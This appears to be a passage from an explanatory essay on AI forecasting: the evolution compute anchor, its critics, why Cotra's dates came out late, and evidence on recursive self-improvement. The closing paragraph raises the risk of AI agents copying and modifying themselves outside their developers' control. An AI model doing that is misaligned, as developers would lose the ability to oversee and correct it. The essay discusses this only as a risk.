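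One copy of the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running it throughout evolutionary history would take 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and that running a computer built for global atmospheric simulation for the same period would take 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. Both are negligible next to 10<sup>41</sup>. But one Minecraft world could not hold 10<sup>21</sup> worms. If each worm needed its own environment of that quality, the total would rise to 5 × 10<sup>48</sup> FLOP.

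Simulating the animals' surroundings would double Cotra's total if it took as much compute as simulating their nervous systems, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s. That would provide 20 billion FLOP/s per square metre of the Earth's surface, enough for a fairly detailed simulation, but only 10,000 FLOP/s per worm. Leaving out the surroundings is therefore a serious problem only if the compute they require has to grow with the number of small animals rather than with the area they live in.

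A blogger called Meandering Moose went further and proposed simulating life atom by atom, which gives an estimate of about 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think even this is too low, because it allows only one operation per atom per second. But it seems unlikely that intelligence depends on so much detail. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the best environment for evolving intelligence probably looks quite unlike nature and rewards abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes. Some abstract environments, such as those in which programs prove theorems, take very little compute to run. Cotra also expected the model to need more compute than its environment, partly because video games and the AI agents playing them used similar amounts.

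POET kept progressing for longer when its obstacle courses were richer, which gives Sempere some support. But the improvement came from a better design and not from a simulation that used more compute, so it shows that someone has to design a suitable world, but not that simulating one would take a lot of compute.

Jennifer Lin, another critic in Ahuja and Schmidt's review, notes that nobody knows how to specify the space of designs that evolution searched. A rerun would need a space that includes something as good as a human brain. Brains have complicated connections, change their structure during life and may follow more complex rules than artificial networks do. If the space lacks such a design, more computing cannot make up for it, just as more computing could not have supplied the functions missing from Lion's search.

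### What directed selection could save

Natural selection was an inefficient way to produce intelligence, because it favoured whatever helped organisms leave descendants. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so a cleverer animal is often at a disadvantage. Animals that die young have little time to benefit from learning. Much selection was driven by contests unrelated to intelligence, such as those between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that had always been lethal also kept recurring.

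An engineer could avoid much of this waste by scoring candidates on a graded series of intelligence tests and by changing the search whenever it got stuck. Shulman and Bostrom think the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they found no good basis for choosing among these figures. In the worst case, the argument from evolutionary algorithms requires savings of about 30 orders of magnitude, and they doubt that it succeeds. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher, proposed reducing the weight of Cotra's evolution anchor from 10% to 3% because he considered evolutionary algorithms much less efficient than the methods people use.

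Rewarding simpler functions in Avida showed that directed selection can make a large difference. But the researchers knew which functions were useful steps, and nobody has a similar list for general intelligence. AlphaEvolve also needs far fewer candidates than blind search, but mainly because its language model was trained on human code.

An estimate that relies more on such savings depends more on what engineers know and less on what evolution did, which brings it close to the argument from problem difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom fall back on that argument after failing to find an estimate of the savings.

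### An estimate from sunlight

Erdil tried to put an upper bound on evolution's computation without counting animals. He treated the Earth as a computer that runs on sunlight, which supplies about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> joules a year. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, so this energy supply limits how many bits could have been erased. Erdil then lowered this limit substantially, because a FLOP takes many erasures, real systems are far less efficient than the physical limit, and most of the energy had nothing to do with evolution. He arrived at 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP a year, or 10<sup>45</sup> over a billion years.

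Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of the human body. They divided the energy a person uses by the number of operations the brain performs, and assumed that the average joule of sunlight produced less computation than a joule in a human body. This gave an upper limit of about 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP. Using only the brain's energy consumption gave 6 × 10<sup>40</sup>. Their best guesses were much lower, between 10<sup>37</sup> and 10<sup>38</sup>.

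These results seem to confirm Cotra's figure, but brain efficiency alone can't account for them. A brain that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations from each joule. At that efficiency, a billion years of Erdil's energy budget would support about 2 × 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP. Reaching 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> also requires assuming that less than a millionth of the energy powered anything like computation. That may be reasonable, since plants capture only a small part of the sunlight and nervous systems receive only a small part of what plants capture. But it is another rough guess, so the estimate is not much more reliable than one based on counting worms.

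An upper bound on the energy that living things used would also not be an upper bound on the energy needed to simulate them because, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out, simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself. A computer might use far more energy to predict how water flows around a worm than the worm uses to swim through it.

### Whether evolution's cost matters to engineers

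The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that we can learn almost nothing about how much computation engineers will need from how much evolution used, because engineers will build intelligence in a different way. He expects progress to depend on new methods, as it did with the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. On this view, extrapolating from the methods of 2020 is like assuming that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could have matched GPT-3 on a large enough computer.

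Carl Shulman, among others, replied that when researchers get more computing power, they tend to find algorithms that make good use of it soon afterwards, so computing power can still predict progress even if the algorithms change. This is a fair defence of forecasting from trends in computing, but a weaker defence of the evolution anchor, because it gives no reason why engineers should need about as much computing as worms used.

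Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against using the anchor as an estimate. An upper limit would still hold if engineers found a method that needed much less compute. The objections about luck, environments and the search space weaken the anchor as an upper limit, because they suggest that even 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP might not be enough. Someone who accepts all of these objections could conclude that the compute evolution used is neither a good estimate nor a safe limit.

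### Why Cotra's dates came out late

Cotra's 2020 report gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, and two years later she moved her own estimate to 2040. Many forecasters now expect it even sooner. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, traces the difference mainly to one number, the speed at which algorithms improve.

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but later data from Epoch AI put the improvement at about 200%. She relied mostly on one study of how much computation it took to match a 2012 image classifier, and she adjusted its estimate of progress downwards. Later research found much faster progress at the frontier than on easy tasks like this one. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

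Cotra's forecast also underestimated the growth of hardware and spending, but by less. Overall, it implied that effective computation, adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but the actual growth was 10.7-fold. Growing by 12 orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the lower rate and 12 at the higher one. The analyst John Crox put the newer figures into a 2023 update of Cotra's model and got a date of 2030.

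The evolution anchor had little to do with the error. When the anchors in the table are ordered by compute, the middle of Cotra's total weight falls on the medium horizon, with or without the evolution anchor. The evolution anchor mainly added to the chance that transformative AI would come very late or not in this century. Astral Codex Ten agrees that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and that a model based only on a human brain and tasks of hours to days would have given nearly the same dates. The article gives the evolution anchor as 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP instead of 10<sup>41</sup>, but this doesn't affect its conclusion.

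The record is less clear on Yudkowsky's criticism. He had predicted that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra's dates, because researchers would find a new approach if the existing one was too slow. Astral Codex Ten says he was right to expect earlier dates, but argues that the existing approach progressed faster than expected. This could be disputed, because since 2024 language models have improved partly by reasoning at length before they answer. That uses computation after training, and Cotra's model measured only training. The article considers this change too small to be the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky had in mind.

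Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026) reports a different problem, raised in a comment by David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had assumed that AI was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, based partly on how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they contained little information about the algorithms of 2020. The evolution anchor has the same weakness, because the number of worms that lived in the past does not depend on the state of AI research.

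Nobody can yet check the anchors themselves, because there is no agreed example of a transformative model whose training compute could be compared with them. The errors found so far concern how fast computing and algorithms improved. If developers eventually trained such a model by gradient descent with 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, the evolution anchor would have been far too high as an estimate. It would still be correct as an upper limit on the compute needed to build intelligence, but the result wouldn't show whether an evolutionary search could do the same with 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.

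## What the limits mean for forecasts of self-improving AI

The evolution anchor estimates the computation needed to produce intelligence once. Many forecasts also depend on what happens afterwards, because an AI that could do AI research might help build a better one, which could then do the same. Whether progress then accelerates depends on two opposing effects. Better systems speed up research, but further improvements usually become harder to find.

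*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the first effect does not yet outweigh the second, though it seems to be getting stronger. The estimate is rough, and a different figure for one of its inputs would reverse the conclusion.

### Chalmers on extending a method

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that people will probably be able to improve whatever method first produces human-level AI, and so produce something more intelligent. He calls a method extendible if it can be improved in this way. Artificial evolution would qualify, because researchers could improve the evolutionary algorithm or run it for longer. Brain emulation might not, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expects that if the first human-level AI were an emulated brain, it would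 help people find an extendible method.

No evolutionary method has produced human-level AI, so nobody can test this claim directly. Researchers have extended many of the weaker methods. Lexicase selection let genetic programming solve more problems, a richer way of describing terrain kept POET going for longer, and AlphaEvolve could edit much longer programs than FunSearch. But people designed all of these extensions, and running a method for longer without them often achieved little. This record supports the idea that engineers can usually extend a method further, but not that methods keep improving without them.

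Chalmers needs a stronger assumption to get from slightly more than human intelligence to far more. He calls it the proportionality thesis, under which increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes 100 times the starting level after 49 generations. Chalmers acknowledges that the thesis might fail. For instance, a 10% increase might lead to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, in which case intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above the starting level.

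The argument applies even without a single measure of intelligence, and even if the system starts below human level. Chalmers points out that any ability is enough if having more of it makes a system better at creating systems with that ability, and he suggests programming as an example. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on nearly the same assumption, but its designers did not show that the agents' skill at self-editing grew in proportion to their benchmark scores.

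### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence, but doubts that its growth would then keep accelerating until it surpassed humans by as much as humans surpass mice. He objects to the proportionality thesis, not to the claim that AI methods can be improved. He considers sustained acceleration an extraordinary claim that needs equally strong evidence, partly because fast growth often fades. For example, a well-known model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

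One of his objections is that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling, but semiconductor research productivity fell by a factor of 18, so companies had to spend far more on research to keep up the pace. Replacing human researchers with AI would not remove this problem, because the easy discoveries would still run out. Evolutionary searches show the same pattern. In Sander's circle-packing search, for example, nearly all the gain from editing came from the first $5 spent. But this is weak evidence about AI research as a whole, because a packing problem has a best possible answer and the search may have been close to it.

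Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can limit a whole process. If nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm become instantaneous and the rest stay the same, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast. The matrix routine that AlphaEvolve improved took up about 5% of Gemini's training time, so even an instantaneous version would have saved no more than that.

His objection about physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the supply of energy, is less relevant to the systems built so far. Most of them stopped improving long before they approached those limits, because they lacked good variants, a suitable evaluator or a large enough search space.

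Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who was perhaps only slightly better at design than an average person but helped to create the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He adds that design ability is different from intelligence, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but could not have done the same work.

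Both replies also apply to self-editing agents. The transfer test in *Hyperagents* compared only two stages of a run. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates an agent's value as a parent separately from its benchmark score.

Thorstad makes a strong case against assuming that acceleration would last through many orders of magnitude. But he grants that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. A forecast for the next few years could therefore include a period of acceleration even if he is right about the long run.

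### When one saving leads to the next

AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Suppose that a training run takes 100 days, that each new model finds one further saving, and that nothing else affects the pace of research. The result depends on how the savings change from one round to the next:

| Round | Saving, if it halves each time | Length of next run | Saving, if it doubles each time | Length of next run |
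|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99.0 days | 1% | 99.0 days |
| 2 | 0.5% | 98.5 days | 2% | 97.0 days |
| 3 | 0.25% | 98.3 days | 4% | 93.1 days |
| 4 | 0.13% | 98.1 days | 8% | 85.7 days |
| 5 | 0.06% | 98.1 days | 16% | 72.0 days |
| 6 | 0.03% | 98.0 days | 32% | 48.9 days |

If the percentage saved halves with each round, the run never gets much shorter than 98 days. If it doubles with each round, the run takes less than half its original time after six rounds. The doubling can't continue past the seventh round, because the eighth would have to save more than 100%.

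Progress can speed up even if the savings shrink slightly, because shorter runs make the rounds more frequent. The second run takes 99 days instead of 100, so progress would speed up if the second saving were above 0.99% and slow down if it were below.

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration in a similar way. They use *A* for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much training compute to reach the same capabilities. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the percentage growth rate of *A* rises as *A* rises, while people, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. The condition is

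*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

where *a* is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when *A* rises by 1% and AI capabilities stay the same. In traditional industries, the corresponding figure is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The other two terms describe the help that researchers get from AI. A 1% rise in *A* raises capabilities by *c*%, and a 1% rise in capabilities raises the rate of new improvements by *b*%.

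This formula also deals with Thorstad's objection that exponential growth in computing power has brought at most linear gains on measures such as chess ratings. Measuring capabilities on a different scale would change *b* and *c* in opposite directions but leave their product the same. Progress can accelerate even if each doubling of compute adds only a fixed number of points to a test score, as long as each point speeds up research enough.

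### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and the total research effort behind it have both tripled each year. On that assumption, research effort has to double every time efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same rate. Since doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, they calculate that acceleration would be self-sustaining if each point raised research effort by more than about 15%.

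They then estimated the actual effect from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point.

At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by about 48%, less than the 100% needed. A 1% saving in training compute, similar to AlphaEvolve's saving in time, would be worth about 0.07 points and raise research effort by about 0.6%, less than the roughly 1% needed. Even so, if feedback stayed at this strength, the model implies that algorithmic progress would eventually be about 2.3 times as fast as it would be with growth in the other inputs alone.

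The 9% figure may be too high. It comes from the engineers' own estimates, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely to be exaggerated. Speeding up engineers also does not speed up the experiments they wait for. Cunningham and colleagues cite another survey, in which technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI. Over the same 16 points, that would be a gain of only 2 to 4% per point.

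There are also reasons to think the true effect is closer to the threshold. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably grown. The threshold would also be lower if algorithms improve faster than assumed. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of tenfold improvement per year instead of threefold. With their other assumptions unchanged, that rate would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% effect. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each unit of effort has produced less progress, which would raise the threshold.

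In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calibration also leaves out the economic loop, in which better AI earns more money to buy more compute.

If the threshold were crossed, the acceleration might not last. Suppose two processes each use half of a company's training compute and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less in designing new architectures. Systems like AlphaEvolve depend on tests that are easy to run, so they seem more likely to cause growth spurts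 than a lasting acceleration.

Progress could also accelerate only in narrow abilities. An AI might speed up its own development by becoming much better at optimising code and solving mathematical problems, without improving as fast at work whose results are hard to check.

### What the companies report

Most of the direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from the companies that build the models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from chatbots that supplied code snippets to agents that can write entire files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says Claude now writes 80% of its code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of the company's coding agent. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

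These self-reported figures show that researchers use AI much more than before, but not how much faster they make discoveries. An agent could write most of a company's code while progress still depended on a few human decisions or on slow experiments. Anthropic has also compared how well models and its researchers choose the next step in a research project. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This result is closer to what a forecaster needs to know, but it also comes from the company's own test.

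In late November 2026, news reports said that Google's Gemini models were improving themselves. The reports were based on interviews with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), he told the *Financial Times* that advances in recursive self-improvement had led to better models and faster development. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he also said the company would keep humans in charge of the process. According to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026), the interview included no figure for the size of the effect.

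The company's own account is more cautious. Kavukcuoglu also discussed the subject on Google DeepMind's podcast episode *Gemini and the path to AGI with Koray Kavukcuoglu* (2026). Schock's *Deepmind* (2026), relaying a summary by the news site The Decoder, reports that Kavukcuoglu considered recursive self-improvement still some way off. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026) reports that AI agents control part of Gemini's computing budget and use it to test hypotheses and train trial models, but that no automatic process produces the next version.

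These statements may conflict less than they seem. METR notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI development, while others reserve it for fully autonomous or ever-faster progress. Google has described such feedback but has not published figures that would show whether it is strong enough to sustain acceleration.

Published experiments don't show this either. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey not yet peer-reviewed, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that some systems have improved how they produce later updates, but only in limited settings, and that existing studies do not establish reliably accelerating self-improvement.

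### How a forecast should change

Forecasts of self-improving AI often answer different questions. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. They also cite a 2025 study that asked for the probability that growth in effective compute, a measure of both better algorithms and more hardware, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. Someone could accept both forecasts, because AI could take over all the research without speeding it up. How much the limits of evolutionary algorithms should change either forecast depends on what caused those limits.

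There is little reason to think that blind evolution is the only route to open-ended intelligence. Language models acquired their abilities mainly through gradient descent, and systems that use them have already found things that blind search did not. If blind evolution were the only route, forecasts should move much later. They would depend on how much computing power is available for the search and whether anyone can design a suitable world for it, and the evolution anchor would be a relevant estimate of the computation required. Progress in language models would bring the date forward only by improving the search or its hardware.

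If evaluation is the main bottleneck, a forecaster should make separate predictions for different kinds of work. Progress could be very fast on code and mathematics that a computer can check, and much slower where a test requires a laboratory experiment or a large training run. If each improvement to a model takes two weeks to test and the next one builds on the result, a hundred improvements would take nearly four years, even if an AI could propose each one in a second. Under this view, a faster test that reliably predicts results at full scale would be a much stronger reason to bring the forecast forward than a new record on a problem that already had a good evaluator.

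Making tests reliable is also an old problem. Ren and colleagues point out that Eurisko depended on its user to judge its results, and that current agents still need a reliable internal way to judge theirs to improve without people.

If evolutionary systems improve mainly because the language models inside them improve, a forecast of language-model progress already includes most of what they will achieve. A separate allowance for evolution would count the same progress twice. The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot results fit this view, since a newer model helped more than self-editing did. Its SWE-bench results fit less well, because the evolved scaffold also helped the newer model a great deal. A small allowance for better scaffolds therefore seems reasonable. It should be larger if evolved improvements are regularly used to train the next model, as AlphaEvolve's matrix routine was.

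Researchers can distinguish the last two explanations by changing the language model and keeping the evaluator the same. If a stronger model produces much better results on tests the search has not used, the old model was limiting the system. If it raises the score only on the original test, the evaluator is probably the problem.

All of these forecasts assume that someone sets up the search and chooses what to reward. Selection can also happen without anyone directing it. In Tierra, programs spread because they were good at getting themselves copied, and some did so by exploiting their neighbours. If AI agents could copy and modify themselves outside their developers' control, the versions that spread most easily would become more common, whether or not they were useful to people. This could happen without self-sustaining acceleration, so evidence that AI research is not accelerating would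 be little reason to think the risk is low.
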